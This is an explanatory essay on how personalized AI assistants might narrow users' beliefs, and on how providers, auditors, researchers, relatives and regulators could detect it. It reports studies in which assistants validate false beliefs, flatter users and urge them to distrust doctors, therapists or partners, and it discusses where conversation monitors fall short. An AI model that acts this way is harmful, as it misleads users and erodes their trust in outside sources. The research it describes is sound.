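Limbaugh's special vocabulary separated his listeners from outsiders, but they could use it with each other. *Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) imagines a future in which people lose even that shared language. In this thought experiment, AI generates almost everything that a woman called Maya reads and watches. She adores a novelist whom the software invented for her, so nobody else has heard of him. Other software rewrites her colleagues' emails in the tone she prefers. When a colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster, Maya has seen one too, but she doesn't know whether it was the same film. She turns down a dinner invitation because she has seen nothing she could discuss with the others, and spends the evening talking to a companion chatbot.

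The idea of a bubble made for one person is older; it appears in Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, for instance. Sarkar adds that words get some of their meaning from shared experiences, so if Maya's experiences are entirely private, her words may sound familiar but mean something different to her. AI translators could keep her conversations running smoothly, and neither side would notice how little they understood each other.

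A mild version could affect Marta. When her doctor calls the diet unhealthy, the doctor means that it raises the risk of heart disease over twenty years. After months of conversations with her assistant about energy and digestion, Marta may take "unhealthy" to mean that the diet makes people feel ill, which she knows is false in her case. If she asks the assistant to summarize the doctor's letter, it might use the word in Marta's sense. Marta would then not change her beliefs in response to the evidence, even if she trusted her doctor completely. This is closer to Pollock's point about missing background than to an echo chamber.

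Nobody has observed a Filter Babel, and today's assistants were trained on writing that millions of people share. Sarkar suggests testing the idea by pairing people who have long used different personalized media, letting an AI mediate between them, and checking whether they draw different conclusions from exchanges that both think they understood. Sarkar also suggests periodically giving many users the same generated story or film, but concedes that they might still interpret it differently. Sarkar doesn't assume that personalization must isolate people. An AI tutor could show users conflicting evidence chosen for their blind spots, although the company providing it might have a conflict of interest if it also generated their entertainment.

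### When the term fits

"Bubble" is a better word than "echo chamber" when an assistant leaves out opposing views but the user would still consider them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of an "epistemic silo", in which an assistant withholds information that it treats as too complex, distressing or irrelevant for its user. Such a silo is a bubble, and so was Marta's situation in April.

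"Dependence" is a more accurate term for people who consult an assistant about nearly everything but still believe others who correct it. The ChatGPT user whose saved memory recorded heavy reliance on its advice, partly because they lacked access to doctors, may be an example. If that user later found a doctor and believed her, the problem had been lack of access rather than distrust.

The term "single-user echo chamber" fits when a user trusts an assistant far more than outside sources on some subject and dismisses those sources before considering what they offer, for reasons the assistant gave her. This stretches Nguyen's definition, because she doesn't have to agree with anyone to belong and nobody will punish her for leaving. But in his account, people in echo chambers resist evidence because their trust in insiders and distrust of outsiders support each other, and this can happen in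 one person's mind.

The source of the distrust matters too. If Marta learned about grain money from an online forum and the assistant only repeated it, she belongs to the forum's echo chamber. If the assistant's answers sustain her distrust, the term "echo chamber" fits her and the assistant in October. The closest documented case is a user in Moore and colleagues' chat logs. A chatbot persuaded this user that others were suppressing a discovery about AI, but the user may still have trusted the people who disagreed.

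## What outsiders can detect from logs, tests and surveys

Any outsider sees only part of what happens between a user and an assistant. Marta's sister, for example, never reads the answers that leave out the cardiologist's objections, and the company that runs the assistant doesn't see how Marta treats her doctor.

### How Clio summarizes conversations

The provider is best placed to detect what an assistant leaves out. It has Marta's conversations, her saved notes and the model, so it could ask the model her flu-shot question again without the notes and compare the answers. But users tell their assistants private things, and no team of employees could read millions of messages a day.

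Anthropic built Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations so that people don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done. For one of Marta's evenings it might write "asks for advice on following an all-meat diet". Its instructions are to leave out private information, which includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.
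2. Clio turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of center points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
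4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Another check removes any cluster whose summary still contains some.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones, and analysts explore them on a map.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so money is not the main obstacle to this kind of monitoring.

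Clio would still probably fail to detect Marta's case. The third step removes the case if it is unusual, and if it is common, it ends up in a cluster with a harmless-looking title like "advice on meat-based diets". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behavior, can't prove that a pattern is absent, and doesn't show what people do after a conversation. Its summaries also describe what conversations contain, so they don't record what the answers omit. Analysts could get closer by changing the question in the first step to "Which well-known objections do the answers leave out?" The model would need to be able to identify those objections, but on diet and vaccines it usually could.

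When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. One such search found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke the rules. A provider can therefore find patterns that no single conversation reveals. Marta's pattern, however, is spread over six months in one account rather than across many accounts with similar requests.

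### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, the first large study of how often its assistant might damage users' judgment. The researchers used Clio's methods to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.

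A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. In a mild case, the assistant might fail to correct a mistaken statistic. In a moderate one, it validates a questionable belief or gives biased information. In a severe one, it confirms a delusion or gives made-up information.

The model rated 0.076 percent of conversations severe, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. Anthropic's summary gives rates of about 1 in 245 for moderate cases and about 1 in 60 for mild ones. If the model flagged Marta's conversations at all, it would probably rate them mild or moderate, because nothing in them resembles a delusion.

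The distortions came mostly from the assistant validating what users already believed, which it did far more often than it made things up. In most of the patterns the researchers found, the problem grew as the conversation went on. This fits the loop in which each agreeable answer leads to a more loaded question.

Some of the results also bear on discrediting. The distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. In a separate category, about moral judgments, the assistant called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Some people who relied heavily on Claude dismissed therapy or their families as no help. A user who accepts that her sister is manipulative has a reason to discount anything the sister says. But some partners really are abusive, and a transcript contains only the user's side of the quarrel.

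Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more critical answer. Still, a provider that waits for complaints is unlikely to hear from satisfied users like Marta.

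### What a single transcript can't show

Sharma and colleagues report that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. This matters a great deal for closure that develops over months, though it may not matter much for delusions that build up within one long chat.

Suppose that in July Marta asks whether nutrition studies are reliable, and the assistant explains, correctly, that many depend on people remembering what they ate. In September it leaves out the health agencies' recommendation when it answers her question about flu shots. In October it warns her that most doctors get little training in nutrition. A reviewer who saw only one of these conversations would probably find a mild problem at most, but one who read all three might notice that the assistant kept giving reasons to doubt official sources and never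 gave any to doubt the enthusiasts.

Closure also involves a change over months, which one transcript can't show. In October, Marta dismisses a trial that she would have read with interest in April. Another user might dismiss the same trial in the same words because he has distrusted doctors for thirty years, and an outsider would need an earlier record to tell the two users apart.

Even the effects of a single conversation are hard to detect. In 0.048 percent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. They consider such figures probably a lower bound, because people may act on a belief later without telling the assistant.

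### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a provider wanted to screen conversations for severe cases automatically. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Assume that 1 conversation in 1,300 is a true case, and that the detector scores 95 percent on both measures, which sounds impressive. These would be its results for 1.3 million conversations:

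| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 64,950 | 1,234,050 | 1,299,000 |
| Total | 65,900 | 1,234,100 | 1,300,000 |

Only 950 of the 65,900 flagged conversations, about 1.4 percent, are true cases. The detector is rarely wrong about a given conversation, but there are so many harmless ones that the 5 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber the true cases. A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of true cases to about 22 percent, and a third to about 84 percent, if the checks made their mistakes independently. But two models that read the same transcript are likely to misread it in the same way.

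Anthropic's classifier must have a much lower false positive rate than this imaginary one. It rated only 0.076 percent of conversations severe, so its false positives can't exceed that share. But if it wrongly rated even 0.04 percent of conversations severe, about half of its severe ratings would be mistakes. Its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, which is a looser standard than an exact match. The figure of 1 in 1,300 is therefore best read as a rough indication, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

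Following users over time could reduce false alarms, because weak signs add up. Suppose a detector flags needless remarks against outside sources in 5 percent of ordinary users' conversations and 20 percent of Marta's. If 1 user in 1,300 is like Marta, only about 0.3 percent of flagged conversations come from such users. Over 100 conversations, though, an ordinary user collects about 5 flags and Marta about 20. A rule that picks out everyone with at least 13 flags would catch about 97 percent of users like her and 0.15 percent of the others, so about a third of the people it picked out would be like her.

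This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random, but a novelist writing about a medical conspiracy would trigger false alarms repeatedly. The invented rates are also optimistic, since nobody has built such a detector and measured how well it works.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry earlier signs of danger from one conversation to another. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In the company's tests spanning several conversations, its updates improved the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others.

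The summaries don't cover situations like Marta's. Extending them to cover closure would mean recording what users believe and whom they have stopped trusting. Those records would be far more intrusive, and the behavior they covered would be far more ordinary. Anthropic writes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and suggests that studying each user's activity across exchanges could help it recognize sustained patterns.

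### Auditors with invented users

Outside auditors can avoid much of the privacy problem by inventing the users, as researchers did with automated accounts on YouTube. Because they decide in advance what is true of each user, they also know exactly what an assistant could have found out. *MemAudit* (2026), which tests what assistants learn about people over time, gives every invented user a background and 31 hidden items, such as skills, life events and preferences about how to receive help.

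Invented users are well suited to paired tests for arguments that an assistant leaves out. An auditor could also have an invented user ask what her doctor will say, and count how often the assistant volunteers a reason to distrust doctors. The audit can't detect whether these remarks reduce trust in doctors, because the users aren't real.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit, tested five commercial assistants through their websites because the interface that researchers use for most large tests lacks long-term memory. The researchers logged in to invented accounts and solved CAPTCHAs by hand. A program then opened chats, typed prompts and saved the answers under three memory settings. Researchers could use the same setup to count arguments that the assistants leave out, rather than privacy leaks.

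Invented users usually lack a long history of conversations. By October the real Marta has had well over a hundred, in which she has also mentioned her sister, her sleep and much else that an auditor wouldn't think to include. An invented Marta may have only a one-page profile or a few scripted chats. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that accounts following fixed rules can be "flat" and predictable, and proposes having AI agents operate the accounts instead.

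Language models don't imitate users very well. *AutoSim* (2026) compared real people searching for information with a model playing that role. The model wrote long, polite, complete requests averaging 37.5 words, while real messages averaged 12.8. A classifier given one real and one simulated message could tell them apart about 88 percent of the time. Searches based on the simulated messages almost never found the passages that real users' searches did. Better instructions made little difference, and only changing the model's weights closed the gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users can also differ from real ones in how much they reveal at a time and how they clarify things.

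These differences could distort an audit in either direction. A simulated Marta who sets out her whole position in one paragraph gives the assistant more to agree with on the first evening than the real one did. But she may never drift from asking whether a diet is safe to asking how soon it will cure her. *BeliefShift* (2026), a test of how opinions change over many sessions, notes that its partly synthetic histories lack the unpredictability of real people, and calls for real logs. Models may also recognize a test. However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it what the evaluation measured changed its behavior substantially.

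### Researchers with donated logs

Outsiders can see a person's past conversations with an assistant if that person donates their logs. According to Dash and colleagues, a ChatGPT export also includes the answers the person rated and a list of the chats they shared with others.

Donated chat histories are worth the effort to collect because they can capture longer conversations than public datasets do. In the 300 histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), conversations averaged 6.0 turns and lasted an average of 16.6 hours from start to finish. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2.6 million users, they averaged 1.7 turns and about 12 minutes. Durations in the donated histories vary enormously, but the average suggests that some people return to the same conversation for days or weeks.

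Later collections are larger. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, going back to each person's first use of ChatGPT. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and traces of the assistants' web searches.

Search traces could be especially useful for detecting omissions. If a trace shows that the assistant found a health agency's page on flu shots but the answer doesn't mention it, researchers don't have to guess what a complete answer would have contained. They would still need to check whether the assistant had a good reason to leave the page out, for example because the page repeated another source.

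Researchers can also use a long log to see discrediting develop. With Marta's export, they could read the July, September and October conversations in order, and might find one in which she pastes in her doctor's letter and asks what is wrong with it. Moore and colleagues had this kind of record for 19 users but coded it only a few messages at a time. A log doesn't show what the assistant would have written without its memory, so researchers would have to ask the model the same questions again without memory to learn what caused the pattern.

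Logs can also omit the instructions that users or companies gave a chatbot, which makes it hard to know whether it flattered someone by default or because that person had asked it to. The transcripts used in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which people had donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, didn't include these instructions.

The larger weakness is that most people don't donate their chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 participants in an earlier study, or 27 percent, completed it and gave their ChatGPT histories. The researchers contacted those 767 again and received 425 histories. They describe the people left in their final analysis as a "multiply selected cohort".

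Donors also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI donated their chats. People who had used chatbots for longer and confided in them more were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to. If intensive use makes closure more likely, donated logs will contain too few cases of it. People who have come to think that researchers are corrupt are also unlikely to send them diaries.

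Fear of exposure seems to be a smaller problem among people who do take part. Jain and colleagues let the students in their study delete any messages they wanted to keep private. Only six students did, deleting 14 messages in all.

### What surveys can ask

Surveys can measure what people believe, how sure they are and whom they trust, which logs leave out. They can detect discrediting directly, but they are poor at detecting omission because people can't report an argument they have never heard. Asking people whether their assistant is one-sided won't help much either. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, people rated a chatbot that took their side as hardly more biased than a neutral one.

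A quiz would work better. If Marta can't name the main medical objection to her diet, her sources have probably left it out. But the quiz wouldn't show whether her assistant, her friends or her newspaper was responsible.

Questions about trust can also mislead, since people who say they distrust doctors may still take the pills doctors prescribe. An experiment within the survey avoids this problem. Everyone reads the same trial result, but half learn that a medical association reported it and half that an AI assistant did. Researchers can do this without deceiving anyone by choosing a result that both have reported. If confidence in the diet falls by 10 points in the group that heard the result from the assistant and by 2 points in the other, the difference must come from the source, because the evidence is identical.

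Even a large difference wouldn't show that assistants caused the distrust, because people who have given up on doctors may turn to chatbots for that reason. Linking survey answers to logs helps. *The Rise of AI Companions* did this for 237 people who donated their logs, and adjusted its results for each person's estimated likelihood of donating. That adjustment relies on what the survey recorded, which included loneliness and relationship status, but suspicion of researchers is harder to record.

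Surveys also measure rare cases poorly, because careless answers can outnumber real cases. If 1 user in 1,300 had reached closure, a survey of 2,000 users would include one or two of them. If 1 percent of respondents ticked boxes carelessly, the survey would include 20 careless respondents.

### What friends and relatives notice

Marta's sister remembers that Marta liked and trusted her doctor in the spring, and she heard Marta call the same doctor a fool in October. No company or researcher has this information. It is good evidence of discrediting because it covers the periods before and after the change and concerns a real person whom Marta once believed.

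Marta's distrust is weaker evidence about the assistant, because it might have come from an online forum or an unpleasant appointment. Her sister has also been arguing with her about the diet, so she could easily mistake ordinary disagreement for a closed mind. A fairer test would be to ask Marta what result would change her mind, then find out whether such a result exists. If it does and Marta immediately asks for stronger evidence, her sister will have learned more than she could from another argument about cholesterol.

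She can't detect omission unless Marta shows her the answers. Even then, she would need a paired test with dozens of answers of each kind, which would take a lot of patience from Marta.

Providers give relatives very little help with this. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate one person for ChatGPT to alert in an emergency. That person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects serious talk of self-harm, trained reviewers examine the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. They can then have ChatGPT send the contact a short notice that gives the general reason for concern but no details of the chat.

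Marta's conversations would never trigger such an alert. Even if the feature were extended to closure, users choose their own contact and can remove that person at any time. Marta would have had to name her sister in April, when she still trusted her sister's judgment, and keep her as the contact through October.

### A study that could detect closure

An experiment could compare real users fairly and ask them directly about trust. Researchers would recruit adults who hadn't yet used an assistant with memory, because switching a feature off may not undo its earlier effects, as the experiment on X suggests. Participants would agree to share their logs and would name several disputed subjects they cared about, such as a diet or a medical treatment.

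The researchers would then randomly assign half of them to use an assistant with memory on and half to use it with memory off, for at least six months. They could do this without the company's cooperation by paying people to keep to one setting, as Gauthier and colleagues did. Both groups' assistants would still adapt within each conversation and tend to agree with everyone, so the experiment would isolate the effect of memory from that of chatbots in general.

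Each month, a program would run paired tests from the account of each person in the memory group, using that person's real profile. The researchers would count the missing arguments and any remarks against outside sources. They would then have to delete the test chats and check that the assistant had saved nothing from them, so that the tests did not become part of the profile.

At the start, after three months and at the end, participants would rate their confidence in a belief from 0 to 100, read a solid finding against it, and rate their confidence again. As in the survey experiment, chance would decide which source presented the finding. Suppose that at the start confidence fell by 12 points whatever the source, and that it still did so at the end in the group without memory. The memory group's results could then point to different conclusions:

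| Result in the memory group after six months | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Few people had heard of the finding, but it lowers confidence by 12 points from any source | The assistant left out opposing views |
| Confidence starts much higher, but strong findings still lower it | Agreement made people overconfident |
| Confidence falls by 12 points when the assistant presents the finding and by 3 when a medical association does | Outside sources lost credibility |
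| Not even the strongest findings from any outside source lower confidence | Closure |

Each measurement exposes participants to a piece of counterevidence, so testing might break up the echo chamber that the researchers are looking for. To limit this, they could use each piece of counterevidence only once, spread the pieces over different topics, and leave some participants untested until the end.

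The study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift that X's algorithm produced. If only 27 percent of participants finished and donated their logs, as in the ChatGPT study, researchers would have to recruit more than 8,000 people. A study of that size could detect a general weakening of people's response to evidence, but it would be too small to count rare cases of complete closure.

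Researchers have already carried out most of the parts separately:

| Part | Closest existing work | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting users, with answers compared with and without their history | Jain and colleagues: 38 people, two weeks | Beliefs and trust measured before and after |
| Repeated use of a chatbot with memory | Data in *When Chatbots Accommodate*: 110 people, weekly sessions for four weeks | A comparison group without memory |
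| Random assignment to a setting on a real platform | Gauthier and colleagues: 4,965 people, seven weeks | An AI assistant, and questions about trust in sources |
| Automated tests of commercial memory | *FORGETMENOT*: five products, three memory settings | Real users |
| Response to counterevidence | Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy beliefs | Months of earlier use, and a comparison of sources |

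None of these studies switched memory on or off at random for months and then measured whether people still believed anyone other than the assistant. Sharma and colleagues call for this general kind of research, including randomized trials, user interviews and analysis of many sessions together. Recruitment would be one of the harder parts of such a trial to scale up. Jain and colleagues invited 80 students, offered each $75 for about five hours' work, and got usable data from 38. Anthropic could run the trial more cheaply than outsiders because it can change the memory setting itself, but it would still have to ask its users whom they trust.

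## Legal access to private conversations and the limits set by encryption

Anthropic can decide whether to run such a trial, but outsiders who want a company's records need its cooperation, its users' consent or a legal right. The broadest such right comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online services.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which puts it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. The category covers search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *ChatGPT designated as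 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so none of the additional duties applied yet in early December 2026.

### What OpenAI will have to do

| Duty | Who learns something | What they could learn about a case like Marta's |
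|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks at least once a year and reduce them | The Commission, and the public through a yearly report | Whether OpenAI has checked what memory does to answers about health |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | The auditor, and the public through a report | Whether OpenAI made that check properly |
| Explain its algorithms on request | The Commission and the Irish regulator | How memory enters an answer, and how OpenAI tested it |
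| Give vetted researchers access to data | Academics and some nonprofits | Patterns across many users |
| Offer an option not based on profiling | The user | What the assistant recommends without her stored notes |

OpenAI must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them, which might include a major change to memory. Memory involves both the design of a company's algorithms and its data practices. The law requires companies to consider both, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a compliance firm's copy of the text.

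Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI chooses the auditor, so the audit is less independent than it sounds. The regulators' right to explanations may be more useful. They can ask about the "design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of an algorithm (quoted from Prighter's copy), so they could ask OpenAI for the results of its own paired tests, or ask why it had never run any.

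Fines can reach 6 percent of global revenue, but they take years. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it 200 million euros in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. At the same pace, a fine for a poor assessment of ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028.

### The search function or the whole assistant

Nobody knows yet how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, including by searching the web. Two days after the designation, the legal scholar Tobias Mast noted in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that the Commission had not published the decision itself. He finds it defensible to classify ChatGPT as a search engine, because the law allows search engines to return results in any format. He also thinks the law's basic approach suits ChatGPT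 well, although some rules fit imperfectly because the drafters had in mind services that distribute other people's content.

According to a Politico report cited in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), the EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine leaves most conversation uncovered. The law should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but may not cover a discussion of whom to vote for.

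Suppose Marta's assistant is ChatGPT. If it searched the web to answer her flu-shot question in September, the law probably covers that answer, including any effect her notes had on the search terms. But its October warning that most doctors get little training in nutrition may not have involved a search. On a narrow reading, the law would therefore apply more reliably to evidence the assistant leaves out of a search than to the reasons it gives her for distrusting her doctor.

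*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the required risk assessment could still cover ChatGPT's chat function. Companies must assess risks from a service "and its related systems", and chat could count as a system related to search. But the paper also mentions that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, a precedent that favors excluding chat.

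Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) went further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT is a search engine even with web access off because it answers open-ended questions from patterns learned from much of the internet. The weak point in this argument is that the law counts a search engine's users by their exposure to indexed information, and a model's weights are not an index in the usual sense. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the law should look at what a service does for people, not how it does it.

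Treating ChatGPT's search and conversation as separate services could also be impractical. ChatGPT can start searches automatically, so the law could cover one message in a conversation but not the next without the user noticing. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. As of February 2026, no court had applied the definition of a search engine to generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

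### Whether an answer is a recommendation

The duty to offer an option without profiling applies to "recommender systems", which the law describes in terms of the order or prominence of information. That description fits a page of links, but a written answer has no visible ranking, even though the software chose which sources to fetch and cite. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks that ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling under EU data protection law, and that turning memory off and using a temporary chat could therefore satisfy the duty.

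This would still leave the current conversation, in which a user may reveal her job, symptoms and politics. A strict regulator might demand that the option also ignore earlier messages in that conversation, but then it could not answer follow-up questions, and hardly anyone would choose it.

The option may not help Marta much, because she would have to select it and she likes her assistant as it is. The experiment on X also suggests that switching personalization off after years of use changes little. The option might mainly help auditors, who need an unpersonalized version of the product to compare with the ordinary one. ChatGPT offers something close to this today, but OpenAI could withdraw or change it, and a legal duty to offer it would make that harder.

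### When an effect on beliefs is "systemic"

The law lists several kinds of systemic risk but doesn't define the term. They include harm to elections and civic discourse, public health, and fundamental rights such as freedom of information, as well as "serious negative consequences" for physical and mental well-being. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the later rules on data access don't define the term either, and that its breadth can complicate researchers' requests.

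One woman's opinion of meat doesn't sound like a systemic risk. If it were, almost any influence on anybody's views could count, and the Commission would have very broad discretion over what chatbots may discuss. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that "quiet, individualised, and hard-to-detect harm" can add up as more people use these systems. Their main examples are a man whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Those cases show how severe the harm can be, but the law also requires companies to consider how probable it is, and two cases provide little evidence of that.

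The scale argument is stronger for omissions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 percent of ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU users ask about flu shots each autumn, and that memory lowers the share of answers mentioning the official recommendation from 70 to 40 percent. About 477,000 more people would get an answer that leaves out the recommendation. A regulator could reasonably treat this as a public health risk without knowing what any of those people believe. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant that often volunteered reasons to distrust doctors.

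It wouldn't cover closure as such. A finding that many users had stopped responding to evidence would require someone to examine the users themselves.

### What vetted researchers could request

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to data for researchers. One covers publicly accessible data and is open to a fairly wide group, including people at nonprofits. It will yield little here because ChatGPT conversations are private. Users can share a conversation through a link, but there is no public directory of shared chats.

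The other route covers data that isn't public. A researcher applies to the regulator of an EU member state, and Ireland's regulator makes the final decision for OpenAI. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) on data access, applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data and can protect it. The regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to send the company a formal request, and can take longer in justified cases.

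The regulation's examples of what researchers may ask for include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. If OpenAI had tested a new memory system this way, the results could supply part of the experiment that outsiders would struggle to afford. They would show how memory changed people's conversations, but probably not whom those people trusted afterward.

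The examples don't include private chats, but the list is open-ended, and the rules allow access to sensitive personal data under strict conditions. The regulator can require researchers to work inside a secure system from which they can't copy anything. A cautious version would resemble Clio. Researchers would supply the questions, a model would read the conversations on the company's servers, and the researchers would receive only totals.

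The worst weakness of donated logs is that people who distrust researchers don't donate. Legal access to private conversations would fix this by including those people without asking them.

There is little experience with this route so far. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using it to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. In Germany, applicants withdrew six of the eight requests that the national regulator had received by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports.

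### What users can obtain for themselves

The GDPR instead lets users request a copy of their own data, as the participants in Dash and colleagues' study did, and pass it to anyone they like. Researchers don't need OpenAI's permission for such a study, and the users know what they are handing over.

Some information will be missing from Marta's export whatever her legal rights are. The export won't include the answers she would have received without her notes, or chats the company has already erased. She can ask for personal data the company inferred about her as well as what she typed, but if the influence of past ratings is spread through a model's weights, the company has no separate file of that influence to send her.

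Other gaps are legal. The GDPR gives people an explanation of the logic behind some automated decisions, mainly those with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. An answer about flu shots probably doesn't qualify. People also have a right to a copy of their data, but providing it must not harm other people's rights, and Marta's chats say a lot about her sister. Her sister could ask OpenAI for data about herself but has no right to read Marta's conversations, even if she is worried about her.

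### Access in the United States

No US federal law gives researchers access similar to the EU's vetted access. Senators first proposed such a law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in 2021, but Congress did not pass it. Some states have rules for the largest AI developers, but these concern catastrophic risks and do not give researchers access to users' conversations.

California comes closest to Europe in giving users access to their own data. Its Consumer Privacy Act lets residents obtain the personal information a business holds on them, which explicitly includes inferences used to build a profile of their preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. Researchers running a data donation study in California could therefore ask participants for much the same material as in Europe. Another Californian law, on companion chatbots, will require operators to report each year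 how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports must not contain personal information, and they don't cover less dramatic changes, such as a growing distrust of doctors.

American courts, however, can get more access to private chats than any researcher can. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced news articles, and the court's confidentiality rules prevent anyone from using the logs to study users' beliefs. Still, users had no say in the order, which covered more than ten times as many conversations as Anthropic analyzed in its study of distorted beliefs.

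### When the provider can't look either

All these rights assume that a company has the conversations. If Marta downloads a model and runs it on her own laptop, her questions, the answers and any notes about her stay on her disk, and no company has them. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make running a model fairly easy, and many capable models are available to download. There may also be no service for the EU to designate, since she is using a file rather than a website.

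Encrypted assistants are harder to build than encrypted messaging apps like Signal, where only the two people talking hold the keys. An assistant is software on a company's server, and it has to read a message to answer it.

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, encrypts the saved chats in its AI assistant, Lumo, with a key that only the user has. The server decrypts each new message just long enough to answer it and keeps no log. Proton can't read old conversations, but users have to trust it not to copy new ones as they arrive.

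Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is built to remove the need for that trust, as is Confer, an assistant from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike. Confer runs the model in a sealed part of the server's hardware that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running there. Apple also publishes the software so that outsiders can examine it. An inspector can then learn exactly how the system works, but not what anyone uses it for.

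Under EU rules, a company that has no access to the requested data can ask a regulator to change the request. The European Commission's regulation lists encryption and the data not existing as possible reasons. The regulator should check whether the claim is justified. Commercial interests do not automatically justify refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions.

### What testers could still do

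Auditors can still test assistants that encrypt users' conversations, such as Lumo and Confer, by opening accounts for invented users and running paired tests as they would on ChatGPT.

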